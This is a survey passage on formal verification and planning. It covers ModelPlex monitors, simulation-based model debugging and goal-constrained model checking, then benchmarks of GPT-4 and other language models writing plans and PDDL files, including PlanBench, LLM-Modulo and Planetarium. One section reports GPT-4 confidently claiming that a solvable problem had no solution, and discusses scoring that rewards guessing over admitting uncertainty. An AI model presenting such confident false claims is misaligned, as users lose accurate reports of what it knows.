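True-or-false beliefs represent speeds, temperatures and water levels poorly. For systems with continuous physics, *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2014) introduced a way to derive the monitor from the verified model by formal proof. The 2016 journal article of the same name explains the method with a water tank that must not overflow.

Let *x* be the current water level, *m* the maximum, and *ε* the longest time between two decisions by the controller. At each decision, the controller may choose any flow *f* that satisfies

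−1 ≤ *f* ≤ (*m* − *x*)/*ε*

A negative flow drains the tank. A positive flow can raise the level by at most *f* × *ε* before the next decision. This is no more than *m* − *x*, so the level cannot pass *m*. This argument is the core of the safety proof, and it depends on the real tank filling as the model predicts.

The monitor compares two successive measurements and tests whether some run of the model leads from the first to the second. If *x*⁺ is the new level and *t* the time since the last decision, the condition for the tank amounts to the limits on *f* above together with

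0 ≤ *t* ≤ *ε*, *x*⁺ = *x* + *f* × *t*, and *x*⁺ ≥ 0

Suppose the tank holds at most 10 litres and now contains 8, and the controller decides at least every 4 seconds. The largest safe inflow is 0.5 litres per second. After 2 seconds at that rate, the level should be 9 litres. If the sensor reads 9.4 litres, which is impossible in the model, ModelPlex starts a fallback action, such as closing the inlet.

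*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), which later applied the method to a safety model for self-driving cars, explains the two parts of the guarantee. The proof shows that every state the model can reach from a safe start is safe, and the monitor shows that the model can get from the last observed state to the new one. Together they imply that the new state is safe.

ModelPlex can also test the controller's choice before the valves move. If faulty software selected an inflow of 0.8 litres per second, the monitor would reject it in time, so the method is useful for unverified controllers. Unexpected behaviour in the physical system is harder to handle, because the monitor can detect it only after it has begun. Mitsch and Platzer can guarantee that the fallback comes early enough only if there is a limit on how far the real system can depart from the model. Without that limit, the monitor still detects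 deviations when it takes a measurement, but it may miss what happens between measurements, and the fallback can only reduce the risk.

The link to measurements addresses a problem that *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) illustrates with a bouncing ball. Renaming the file that contains a verified model of the ball to "car" and proving it again wouldn't make any car safer. A monitor derived from that model would probably reject a real car's movements almost at once.

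ModelPlex comes with a proof that its monitor is correct for the model. Ferrando and colleagues' method had a weaker guarantee. In 2018, they had yet to show that the environment generated for the model checker matches the expression behind the monitor, and they listed this as future work. But ModelPlex requires equations for the physics, and nobody has equations for human actions such as hospital staff locking a door.

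### Searching for discrepancies in simulation

A monitor can detect a problem only once the robot runs into it. In *Simulation-Based Debugging of Formal Environment Models*, Meywerk, Niedzwiecki and colleagues searched for problems in advance by comparing a formal model of a kitchen with a physics simulator.

The main difficulty is deciding what to simulate. The formal model divides the kitchen into regions, while the simulator uses exact coordinates, so infinitely many simulated states correspond to each formal one. The engineer first chooses a kind of state to investigate, such as the state after a successful drive across the kitchen. A verification program then searches the formal model for a run of the robot's plan that reaches such a state. The method picks exact starting coordinates at random from the corresponding regions, performs the same actions in the simulator and compares the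 simulated final state with the formal one. If they agree, it tries other coordinates until a statistical estimate gives 99% confidence that no starting point would lead to a disagreement. It then moves to the next run.

Meywerk and colleagues tried this on three plans for carrying kitchen items to a table and found three faults in the formal model:

- The robot sometimes dropped an object while driving, which the model did not allow for.
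- A drawer that the robot had left open sometimes blocked its way. This also exposed a flaw in the plan, which closed a drawer only if the spoon was not in it.
- The model treated several nearby positions as one region, but the robot could see and reach the spoon from only some of them.

The first discrepancy appeared after 12 simulations for the first plan, 11 for the second and one for the third. After the researchers corrected the second plan and its model, 20 more simulations showed no discrepancies. Every search took less than five minutes of simulation.

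A reported discrepancy is a real difference between the model and the simulator, although the error may be in the simulator. The 99% figure deserves more caution because it assumes that the final coordinates depend linearly on the starting ones, with normally distributed errors, and this assumption fails when a spoon slips out of a gripper. The searches also began from actions that succeed in the formal model, so they could reveal actions that the model wrongly permits but not those it wrongly forbids, such as taking the hospital lift without a key.

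### Counterexamples that no planner would produce

Planning researchers worried about faulty domain files too, because a wrong precondition or effect can lead a planner to an unsafe plan. In an early application to space missions, engineers tested the planning agent that controlled the Deep Space 1 probe. A common approach was to translate the domain into the language of a model checker and check whether any sequence of actions could break a safety rule. *Goal-constrained planning domain model verification of safety properties* (Shrinah and Eder, 2018) notes that this approach ignores the planner's goal, so the model checker may flag sequences that no sound planner would produce.

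Earlier published work contained such a case. The task was to schedule five activities that each produce a block of data. The buffer held four blocks, and two other activities could free space in it. The model checker returned a schedule that ran both of these first, when the buffer was still empty, and then had no room for the fifth block. A planner would have discarded this schedule because it does not reach the goal.

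Shrinah and Eder's main example is a diver who photographs underwater caves and uses up an oxygen tank with every swim or photograph. The safety rule is that the diver must never be under water, away from the entrance, without a full tank within reach. With the goal left open, the tools found a short counterexample in which the diver prepares one tank, enters the water, swims to the first cave and drowns. But the diver takes no photograph and never returns to the surface, so no planner would propose this sequence.

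The remedy is to include the goal in the search. If *p* is the safety rule and *g* the goal, the model checker tries to refute

not (eventually not *p*, and eventually *g*)

The model is also changed so that no action is possible once the goal holds. Any counterexample must then break the rule on the way to the goal. For the diver, neither the model checker Spin nor the planner MIPS-XXL found such a counterexample.

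This result covers only one starting state and one goal, and only planners that never add unnecessary steps. The restriction may still be worthwhile, because an engineer who takes a false alarm seriously may add a needless precondition to block it, which would be as hard to notice as the one on the hospital lift.

In one of the diving tests, Shrinah and Eder gave the tools only half of the goal, taking the photograph, and left out the return to the surface. The tools returned a plan in which the diver takes the picture and drowns. Shrinah and Eder dismissed this counterexample because no legal goal would omit the return. But if someone did omit it, a sound planner could produce this plan and VAL would accept it. The safety rule exposed the omission because it stated what people wanted separately from the goal.

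### Failures without a violation

A monitor depends on what the sensors report. In Ferrando and colleagues' system, the monitor receives the same beliefs as the agent. If a faulty sensor reports that an icy road is safe, the agent accelerates and the monitor finds nothing wrong. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extended ModelPlex to systems whose state the sensors only partly measure, but a monitor still needs some measurement related to the fault.

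Some requirements also cannot be judged while the system is running. If the sample must eventually reach ward B, a robot standing in the corridor has neither met the requirement nor broken it, however long it has been there. Ferrando and colleagues describe a version of temporal logic, LTL3, that adds the value "inconclusive" for such cases. If the requirement included a deadline, it would be either met or broken by that time, but somebody would have to choose the deadline.

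The monitor can also report a violation too late. Suppose the water tank holds 10 litres, but an engineer enters 12 as the maximum. The safety proof still succeeds. The monitor reports a mismatch only after the tank overflows, when the level stops rising and the next measurement is lower than predicted.

A run without violations is evidence that the model was accurate for the states the system visited, but not that the goal was right. Ferrando and colleagues' original cruise-control program passed model checking without any restrictions on what the driver might do, so a monitor had no assumptions about the driver to check. Yet the program would brake in unsafe conditions even while the driver was accelerating, and they consider it important that an autonomous car cannot override its driver. The formula they had verified did not include this requirement, and they recognized the fault because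 they knew how they wanted a car to behave.

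## 2022 to 2024: language models write plans directly

Planners or hand-written programs decided what a system should do in the work on monitors. By 2022, researchers were also asking language models for whole plans, and several reported that this worked. These claims were hard to judge because readers tend to accept a plan that looks sensible, such as a list of steps for organizing a wedding, even if nobody can say whether it would succeed. Planning researcher Subbarao Kambhampati's group at Arizona State University therefore gave language models problems from the planning literature and used VAL to check the answers.

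The scores from these tests are now history. They describe language models released up to mid-2024, and later ones have overtaken them.

### PlanBench

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) takes its problems from two standard planning domains. In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges coloured blocks into towers. It can hold one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. In Logistics, trucks carry packages within cities and aeroplanes carry them between cities. The researchers added results for GPT-4 in 2023.

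A program generates random problems in PDDL, and fixed templates turn them into English. The language model receives the rules of the domain, usually an example problem with its solution, and a new problem. Other templates turn the model's answer back into PDDL, and VAL checks the result against the original files. If no plan can be extracted from the answer, it counts as wrong.

PlanBench measures errors in plans, and its design leaves little room for a wrong specification. The English descriptions are translated from the PDDL, so the file contains the intended goal by definition. In the hospital example, somebody has to turn the nurse's intent into a PDDL file, and PlanBench does not measure errors in that step.

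It has eight kinds of task. GPT-4's results on Blocksworld were:

| Task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Write a valid plan | 206 of 600 (34.3%) |
| Write a plan with the lowest possible cost | 198 of 600 (33%) |
| Decide whether a plan is valid and, if not, why | 352 of 600 (58.6%) |
| Predict the state after a sequence of actions | 191 of 600 (31.8%) |
| Write a new plan after an unexpected change | 289 of 600 (48.1%) |
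| Extend the pattern of an example plan to a new problem | 141 of 500 (28.2%) |
| Reuse the beginning of an example plan | 392 of 600 (65.3%) |
| Solve the example problem again with its goal reworded | 58% to 87%, depending on the change |

The low score for predicting states is surprising because this task requires no search. The language model only has to apply the transition rule to one action after another, as VAL does. GPT-4 did much better on the last two tasks, where most of the answer was already in the prompt. Language models may draw on two distinct planning abilities, according to statistical evidence in *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026), which analyzes a different benchmark.

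Most people find Blocksworld easy. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 (78%) wrote a valid plan.

### The same problems under new names

The benchmark also includes versions of Blocksworld with different names. In one, "pick up" becomes "attack", "on the table" becomes "planet" and "hand empty" becomes "harmony". In another, random strings replace the names. A planner treats all the versions as the same problem, because it uses names only to tell things apart. For GPT-4, the names made an enormous difference. The table gives the number of problems it solved out of 600:

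| Prompt | Ordinary names | Misleading names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solved example | 206 | 26 | 12 |
| No example | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| One example that spells out the state at every step | 214 | 54 | – |

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the test on newer language models in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (2024). Without an example, Claude 3 Opus solved 356 of the 600 ordinary problems, well ahead of GPT-4. It solved none of the problems with misleading names, and no other language model in the comparison solved more than one.

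This evidence has two weaknesses. The 50 people saw only the ordinary version, so the study doesn't show how much new names would have hurt their performance. The English prompts also contained at least one mistake. When the hand stacks a block, it should stop holding the block, and the block should become clear. A renamed prompt that Valmeekam and colleagues print uses the word for "holding" instead of the word for "clear", so the action makes the same fact both true and false. The prompt printed with PlanBench has the right word. VAL couldn't detect the mistake because it uses only the PDDL files, not the English prompts.

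The wrong word probably does not explain the collapse. GPT-4 also failed the problem printed with it, even though the shortest solution to that problem stacks a block only in the last step, where the wrong word makes no difference to the goal.

### What the wrong plans looked like

In one Blocksworld problem, the starting tower was, from top to bottom, yellow, red, orange, blue. The goal was to have red on yellow and yellow on blue. GPT-4's first plan was:

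```
1. unstack red from orange
2. put down red
3. unstack orange from blue
4. stack orange on red
5. unstack yellow from red
6. stack yellow on blue
7. pick up red
8. stack red on yellow
```

The plan fails at step 1, which requires the red block to be clear, because the yellow block is still on top of it. VAL reported this unmet precondition. The error is the same kind as unloading the blood sample at ward B while the robot is in the corridor.

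The researchers sent VAL's message back to GPT-4 and asked for another plan. Its fourth attempt took the tower apart correctly, but then put red on yellow before moving yellow onto blue. The steps were right but in the wrong order, because the hand could not lift the yellow block with red on top of it. The goal had listed the two conditions in that order, and GPT-4 may have followed the list. Its seventh attempt contained no impossible step, but ended with yellow on red and red on orange. VAL reported that neither goal condition held, so the plan was, in VAL's terms, executable but not valid.

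A language model may also invent an action or an object. For the hospital robot, it might write `refrigerate s1`, or send the sample through a ward that isn't in the problem file. VAL would detect either error because the action or ward isn't defined in the files. Valmeekam and colleagues saw no invented actions in their experiments, where the prompt always listed the available ones. Invention is a greater risk without such a list. SayCan, an early robot system, had to limit a language model's suggestions to actions the robot could perform. Even with the list, some plans for Valmeekam and colleagues' renamed problems gave an action the wrong number of objects.

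To see how far off GPT-4's plans were, the researchers also checked them under looser rules. The loosest test ignored every precondition and every deleted fact, so any action could happen at any time, and a fact stayed true once an action had added it. A plan failed only if it lacked an action that would add part of the goal. About 39% of the Blocksworld plans still failed, so many of GPT-4's mistakes could not have been fixed by reordering the steps.

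### Retrieval and guessing

Kambhampati and colleagues think that language models produce plans by approximate retrieval. On this view, a language model has been trained on a huge number of texts about stacking, delivering and cooking, and assembles something similar when asked for a plan. It may have good general knowledge of actions and their effects, but it doesn't work out how the actions interfere with each other, as when stacking one block on another prevents the hand from lifting the lower one.

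The renaming results are the main evidence that the models relied on familiar words rather than the stated rules, since changing the names should not affect a method that works from the rules. PlanBench also showed that GPT-4 did not reliably do better on problems with shorter solutions, which are usually easier for a planner. An older model, InstructGPT-3, failed some problems it had previously solved when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced the example in the prompt with a different one.

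Kambhampati and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that a language model cannot do principled reasoning on its own, because it spends the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question. This argument is strongest against models that answer immediately, since a model that first writes pages of intermediate working spends more computation on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that asking for such steps changes the original task, though the change matters little to a user who only wants a valid plan.

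Some of the group's own results also fit the retrieval account less well. Training GPT-3 on 1,000 Blocksworld problems with their solutions raised its score from 6 to 122 out of 600. The researchers called this a limited effect, which is fair if the aim is a reliable planner, but the score rose twentyfold. *Exploring and Benchmarking Planning Capabilities of Large Language Models* (2024), by Bohnet, Nova and colleagues at Google DeepMind, also reported gains from training on optimal plans. Training may have given the models more similar cases to retrieve or taught them a more general procedure, and the higher scores are consistent with either. The experiments are strong evidence that these particular models depended on familiar wording, but weaker evidence that language models cannot plan, a claim that results from stronger models have since put in doubt.

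Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), approach hallucination from statistics. Their argument about the initial training on text starts from the fact that a language model gives every possible text a probability. Anyone could use these probabilities to sort valid texts from wrong ones, by counting a text as valid if its probability is above a certain threshold. If this sorting often fails, the language model must also generate many wrong texts. Kalai and colleagues prove the following bound:

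err ≥ 2 × err_sort − |*V*|/|*E*| − *δ*

Here err is the chance that the language model generates a wrong text, and err_sort is the error rate when sorting an even mixture of valid texts and random wrong ones. *V* is the set of valid texts, *E* the set of plausible but wrong ones, and *δ* measures a kind of miscalibration in the model's probabilities. If wrong texts far outnumber valid ones and *δ* is small, a sorting error of 10% means that at least about 20% of the model's output is wrong.

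Kalai and colleagues' clearest examples of hallucination involve birthdays and other arbitrary facts, which can't be inferred from a pattern. Plans are different, because the rules in the prompt determine which ones are valid. The theory also covers errors that occur when a model has learned a real pattern poorly, and wrong plans seem to be errors of this kind. PlanBench's results broadly fit the theory, since GPT-4 was bad at both writing plans and judging them. But they confirm it only loosely, because asking GPT-4 whether a plan is valid isn't the same as measuring the probabilities used in the theorem.

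The other half of their account concerns later training and testing. Most tests award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right therefore earns *p* points on average, so developers who tune language models for such tests encourage guessing. PlanBench uses this scoring too. A hospital would score differently, because a robot that asks for help is usually better than one that delivers the sample to the wrong place.

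None of these studies changed PlanBench's scoring to see whether GPT-4 would then write fewer wrong plans, so the incentive to guess is a plausible explanation that has not been tested directly. The models' answers on the renamed problems are suggestive, though. GPT-3.5 mostly answered that no solution existed, and GPT-4 did the same in one run after VAL had rejected several of its plans. That problem had a four-step solution, so GPT-4 made a confident false claim when it would have been more accurate to admit uncertainty.

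The two accounts are compatible, because retrieval would explain why a plan breaks the rules and incentives would explain why a language model presents it without warning. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), which presents a questionnaire on how reliable people find language models, lists two further explanations, neither of which shows why new names should ruin a plan. One is a proof that no language model can be right on every input, and the other is the tendency of human raters in training to prefer answers that agree with them.

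### GPT-4 as its own critic

If a language model could detect its own mistakes, it could correct them without VAL. Many researchers expected this to work, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2025), using tasks where a simple program can check whether an answer is correct.

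The experiments used Blocksworld, with ordinary and misleading names, and two other puzzles. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points match. GPT-4 wrote an answer, then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it judged the answer wrong, its criticism went into the next prompt along with all the earlier attempts. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved an answer or after 15 rounds.

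For comparison, the researchers replaced the critic with a sound checker, such as VAL for the planning tasks. They also tried a version with no criticism at all, in which GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times and the checker picked out a correct answer if there was one. Each condition covered 100 problems per task:

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Sound checker reports the first error | Sound checker, repeated tries without criticism |
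|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 38% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% | 68% |
| Blocksworld, misleading names | 4% | 0% | 8% | 9% |

Self-criticism made graph colouring much worse because GPT-4 rejected nearly every answer, so the loop discarded good answers and went on to worse ones. In a separate test of its judgment, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and 100 of 103 valid plans for the renamed blocks. In ordinary Blocksworld, self-criticism helped, though far less than VAL did. GPT-4's judgment was more balanced there, but it still approved 64 of 345 invalid plans.

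In one example, the goal was a tower with yellow on blue, blue on red, and red on orange. After two rejected attempts, GPT-4 wrote a plan that put blue on red, orange on blue, and yellow on orange. Every step was possible, but two of the three goal conditions were false at the end. GPT-4 approved the plan, and the loop stopped. VAL would have reported the two unmet conditions.

GPT-4 was even worse at explaining errors than at noticing them. Forty of its own Blocksworld plans contained an impossible step. It recognized 25 of these as invalid, but never correctly named both the first failing action and its unmet preconditions. Its criticisms of graph colourings often mentioned links that didn't exist. A language model that receives such criticism may change parts of its answer that were already correct.

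Stechly and colleagues concluded that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a sound checker, and that the content of the feedback matters little. This holds for three of the four rows. In ordinary Blocksworld, however, the model scored 60% when told only that its plan was wrong and 87% when told the first error. With 100 problems, that difference is probably too large to be due to chance. Specific feedback seems to help when the language model already has a fair idea of the domain.

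### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues built their proposal, the LLM-Modulo framework, around this division of labour. The language model proposes plans, and external programs decide whether to accept them:

1. The language model writes a candidate plan.
2. A translator, which may be another language model, puts the plan into the notation that each checker needs.
3. The checkers test it. Some enforce strict requirements, as VAL does. Others judge matters of style, and these may be language models too.
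4. If all the strict checkers accept the plan, the loop returns it.
5. Otherwise, a controller combines the errors into a new prompt, and the loop starts again.

For the blood sample, a language model's first plan might move the robot straight from the laboratory to ward B. VAL reports that the two places are not linked. The next plan goes through the corridor but omits the unloading step, and VAL reports that the sample is not at ward B. The language model adds the missing step, and VAL accepts the plan.

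Valmeekam and colleagues had tried such a loop on problems that GPT-4 had failed at first, 50 from each domain. Within 15 rounds of feedback, GPT-4 solved 41 of the Blocksworld problems (82%), 35 of the Logistics problems (70%) and 5 of the Blocksworld problems with misleading names (10%). The successful runs in the two ordinary domains took fewer than four rounds on average. Because these were all earlier failures, the total success rate on Blocksworld would be higher, at about 88% if the sample was typical.

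If the translation in step 2 is accurate, the loop guarantees soundness but not completeness, as does filtering through VAL alone. Kambhampati and colleagues explicitly limit the guarantee, describing the plan as correct "by its model". If the language model never proposes a valid plan, the loop runs out of rounds without showing whether one exists.

An ordinary planner can offer the same guarantee, often with far less computation, as Kambhampati and colleagues concede for problems that a planner can handle. They think their loop has the advantage when requirements are hard to express in a planner's language, because each checker needs to test only one aspect of the plan. Their example is travel planning, with checkers for the budget and for common-sense requirements such as a variety of sights. The loop raised GPT-3.5's success rate about sixfold from the best earlier method's 0.7%, so most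 plans still failed.

Even a wrong plan can be a useful starting point for another planner. LPG, which repairs a draft plan step by step, needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's Blocksworld plans and 15.8 when it started from nothing. This advantage disappeared when the problems used misleading names. But Valmeekam and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy, time or mental effort between 48 people who were given GPT-4's suggestions and 49 who worked alone. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion.

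### Where the checkers get their models

In the Blocksworld tests, VAL used task definition files written by planning researchers. A hospital has no such files until somebody writes them. Kambhampati and colleagues propose that a language model also help write them. The model suggests actions, with their preconditions and effects, once per domain, and an expert corrects them before VAL uses them. It also helps the user fill in details missing from the request for each problem. In the travel case, the language model also wrote the code for several checkers and, with light human supervision, listed the checkers to use.

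Kambhampati and colleagues involve people at both points because they do not treat these drafts as reliable. The guarantee then depends on how well those people review the drafts, but the two case studies measured only how many plans succeeded.

The loop can even turn a good plan into a bad one. Suppose the draft problem file wrongly names ward D as the destination. The language model first works from the nurse's own words and proposes a plan that takes the sample to ward B. VAL rejects this plan and reports that the sample is not at ward D. The language model then revises the plan until the robot goes to ward D, and VAL accepts it. VAL checked both plans correctly against the problem file, but only the first plan did what the nurse asked.

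## 2023 to 2024: language models write the formal model instead

In the LLM-Modulo loop, a language model generates the plans. Other researchers had the model write PDDL files instead and left the planning to an ordinary planner. Planners had been solving problems like Blocksworld for decades, but their input must be in PDDL. Turning an English request into PDDL looks like translation, which language models do well.

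### Writing the problem file

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) described an early system of this kind. An expert writes the domain file once and adds one worked example, which pairs a short problem in English with its problem file. For each new request, GPT-4 writes a problem file, and a planner called Fast Downward searches for a plan. GPT-4 then translates the plan into English.

Without a worked example in the prompt, GPT-4 had no successes in any of the seven test domains. For a five-block problem, it wrote a file that looked fine but used an invented fact, `empty`, for the empty robot arm and did not state that the bottom block was on the table. With the example, it wrote a file that the planner could solve.

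The next table compares the two approaches, both with an example in the prompt. Each domain had 20 tasks, and the plan did not have to be the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 writes the plan | GPT-4 writes the problem file |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting a floor) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
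| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers and climbing them) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing flat tyres) | 15% | 90% |

Liu and colleagues also tried the system on a real robot that had to take a mustard bottle to the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner sent the robot past the recycling bin on its way to the pantry, at a cost of 22. GPT-4's own plan went to the pantry first and came back for the can, at a cost of 31.

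Most of the failures came from problem files the planner could not solve. In Floortile, for instance, GPT-4 left out facts about which tiles were next to each other. The same mistake in the hospital would be to omit `(linked corridor ward-b)`. The planner would report that no plan exists, and the nurse would know something had gone wrong.

Other mistakes don't stop the planner. Writing ward D for ward B leaves the task as easy as before, and dropping the cool-box constraint makes it easier. Zuo and colleagues later criticized evaluations like this one for relying on whether a planner could solve the file, since a solvable file may have nothing to do with the request. The 90% for Blocksworld is therefore better evidence that GPT-4 can write usable PDDL than that it described the right task.

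### Writing the actions

LLM+P needs an expert to write the domain file. In *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to write that file too, one action at a time. The prompt described the robot and the action in English, gave two examples from Blocksworld, and listed the kinds of fact GPT-4 had defined so far. GPT-4 returned the action's preconditions and effects, along with any new kinds of fact it needed.

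After GPT-4 had written the last action, the researchers ran the whole process again with the complete list of facts, because an early action may depend on a fact that GPT-4 defines only later. For example, GPT-4 might overlook that a cupboard can be closed until it has written the action for opening one.

GPT-4 also had to write an English explanation of each new kind of fact. These explanations resemble Zave and Jackson's designations, and they let a person who can't read PDDL review the actions.

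The experiments covered 41 actions: 22 for a one-armed household robot, 13 for changing tyres and 6 for Logistics. Graduate students who knew PDDL found 59 errors in GPT-4's versions, 53 of them in the household domain. GPT-3.5 made more than 350. Only three of GPT-4's errors were in syntax, not counting simpler ones that the researchers' scripts had already caught. The other 56 were factual, such as missing preconditions and effects.

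Some of these factual errors resemble those in the hospital robot example. GPT-4's action for picking up an object did not check whether anything was stacked on top of it, even though GPT-4 had already defined the facts about stacking. A planner could use this action in a plan that fails in the kitchen, just as the hospital planner sends the robot to a locked door. For slicing food, GPT-4 required the food to be both on a cutting board and on a piece of furniture, which its own definitions made impossible. That precondition blocks a useful action, as requiring a key for the lift does in the hospital.

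A program such as VAL can find syntax errors, but people had to find the factual ones. GPT-4 was good at acting on their corrections. In a typical message, they told it that an item can no longer be picked up after being mashed. The researchers needed 59 messages to fix the 56 factual errors, because they had to repeat one message and GPT-4 twice introduced a new error while fixing an old one.

This shows that GPT-4 can repair a domain file when an expert points out the errors, but Guan and colleagues did not study whether ordinary users would notice them. They expect that users will notice some errors only after seeing a bad plan, and warn that people may "inadvertently" certify a wrong model as correct.

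When the planner finds no plan, they suggest asking the user for one that should work. VAL can then report the first precondition that the plan fails to meet. This would not expose the unnecessary lift key in the hospital, because the planner finds a plan there.

With the corrected files, GPT-4 only had to translate each instruction into a goal, because the researchers supplied the starting state. They tried 27 household tasks and 21 Logistics tasks:

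| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 writes the plan | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 writes the plan and revises it after feedback from VAL | 48% | 33% |
| GPT-4 writes the goal and Fast Downward plans | 95% | 100% |

All the failures in the last row came from wrongly translated goals.

The planner did worse than GPT-4 in two ways. Some of the household instructions that Guan and colleagues used required things to be done in a certain order, which the facts in the domain file could not express. GPT-4's own plans all kept to that order, even when they contained other mistakes. The planner also sometimes did odd things that GPT-4 seldom did, such as putting a knife down on the toaster. Nothing in the files ruled this out, and people rarely think to forbid it. Translating a request into PDDL can lose preferences that the language model would have followed if it had written the plan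 itself.

### Where the errors go

A planner like Fast Downward returns only plans that are valid for the files it receives. Running VAL on its output is still a sensible way to test the planner for bugs, but it no longer catches the language model's mistakes, because those are now in the files.

To measure how often a language model specifies the wrong task, researchers have to compare its file with a correct one. This is harder than comparing text, because many different files can describe the same task. Two equivalent files can list the facts in a different order, use different names for the blocks, or differ because one omits goal conditions that follow from the others.

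### When two problem files describe the same task

Zuo and colleagues built Planetarium around an exact definition of sameness. Let *L*₁ and *L*₂ be the sets of possible facts in two planning tasks that follow the same transition rule. The tasks are equivalent if there is a one-to-one matching *f* from *L*₁ to *L*₂ that turns all of the following in the first task into their counterparts in the second:

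- the set of possible states
- the starting state
- the set of goal states
- the actions, with their preconditions, added facts and deleted facts

The definition compares the states that satisfy each goal, so two goals can be written differently and still be equivalent. In practice, both problem files use the same domain file, so the algorithm only has to match their objects.

Take a tower of two blocks, with *a* on top of *b*, and a request to reverse it. A full description in PDDL would be:

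```
(:init (on a b) (on-table b) (clear a) (arm-empty))
(:goal (and (on b a) (on-table a)
            (clear b) (arm-empty)))
```

Suppose a language model writes the same starting state but shortens the goal to `(on b a)`. The algorithm compares the two files in four steps:

1. It turns each starting state and each goal into a scene graph, a network with one point for every object and one for every fact. Numbered arrows run from a fact to its objects. For `on b a`, arrow 1 leads to *b* and arrow 2 to *a*.
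2. It settles the easy cases. If the files have different numbers of objects, or their starting graphs don't match, they are not equivalent. If everything already matches, they are.
3. It completes each goal with the facts that must hold in every goal state the actions can reach. If *b* is on *a* and there are no other blocks, then *a* has to be on the table, nothing can be on *b*, and the arm has to be empty. The short goal becomes the full one.
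4. It joins each starting graph to its completed goal graph at the objects they share. It then looks for a one-to-one matching between the two joined graphs that preserves every arrow and label. Such a matching is called an isomorphism, and here there is one.

Other goals that a language model might write for the same request have different outcomes:

| Goal in the file | Goal after completion | Outcome |
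|---|---|---|
| `on b a` | `on b a`, `on-table a`, `clear b`, `arm-empty` | Correct |
| `on-table a` | `on-table a` | Solvable, but *b* need not end up on *a* |
| `on a b` | `on a b`, `on-table b`, `clear a`, `arm-empty` | Solvable by doing nothing |
| `on a b` and `on b a` | – | Parseable, but no plan exists |

In the third row, the goal on its own has the right shape, a tower of two blocks. The mistake shows up only in the joined graph, where *a* is on top both before and after. If the request had been for any tower of two blocks, this file would have been correct. For requests like that, the algorithm has a second mode that compares the starting and goal graphs separately.

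Zuo and colleagues prove that the algorithm returns yes exactly when the definition holds. It took 12 milliseconds per comparison on a laptop. But the third step uses rules they wrote by hand for each domain, which is one reason the benchmark has only three domains. Every comparison also needs a correct file as a reference. The algorithm is therefore useful for measuring errors but not for catching them in a hospital, which wouldn't need a language model to write files if it already had a correct one for every errand.

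The definition also ignores names, which works better for blocks than for hospital wards. Suppose wards B and D both open off the corridor and nothing else in the files distinguishes them. Swapping the two names turns a file that sends the sample to ward D into one that sends it to ward B, so the definition treats the files as equivalent even though the nurse cares which ward gets the sample.

### 94.4% solvable, 24.8% correct

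Planetarium contains 145,918 English descriptions, each paired with a correct problem file. Of these pairs, 85,605 come from Blocksworld, 54,141 from Gripper (where a robot carries balls between rooms), and 6,172 from a simplified version of Floortile. Zuo and colleagues generated them from hand-written templates for 73 tasks. Some descriptions are explicit and list every fact, such as block 1 being on block 2. Others are abstract and might give only a general goal, such as having all the balls in one room.

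Each language model received a description and the domain file, but no worked example. Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% were parseable and 94.4% were solvable, but only 24.8% were semantically correct. Abstract descriptions and problems with many facts were especially hard.

To decide whether a file was solvable, the researchers ran a planner on it and checked the resulting plan with VAL. VAL therefore approved plans for nearly all of GPT-4o's files, including the large majority that failed the equivalence test. The figures also show how little its approval was worth as evidence about the translation. A file picked at random from GPT-4o's output had a 24.8% chance of being correct. Once we learn that the file is solvable, the chance rises to

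24.8 / 94.4 ≈ 26.3%

Solvability can only be informative if wrong files tend to be unsolvable, and here hardly any were.

Part of the gap comes from added object types, a less worrying kind of error. In PDDL, an object can have a type, as in `b1 b2 - block`. Published versions of Gripper often use types, and versions of Blocksworld use them less often. Planetarium's versions have no types, but the language models kept adding them, even with the domain file in the prompt. The equivalence test counts a problem file with added types as wrong. When Zuo and colleagues ignored the types, scores rose considerably.

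Many of the rejected files must therefore have had the right objects in the right places, along with labels that the domain file didn't define, so the 24.8% doesn't mean that GPT-4o misunderstood three requests out of four. These labels are still hallucinations in the sense used here, since the language models seem to have copied a familiar version of the domain instead of following the one they were given. But they are much less serious than a wrong destination, and a program that compared the problem file with the domain file could find or remove them. When types were ignored, the language models did worse on less common domains, which also suggests that they relied on familiar examples.

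Further training helped to a limited extent. Google's Gemma 2 27B model got the highest score, 34.2%, after the researchers trained it on Planetarium's own examples. The test was demanding because it used arrangements of blocks and balls that were absent from the training examples, which also included no Floortile problems.

### Requests that sound like people

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They had language models write both the domain file and the problem file, and found that most sufficiently large models could do this effectively. To score the files, they ran a planner on them and used VAL to check the resulting plan against the correct files, which the language model had not been given.

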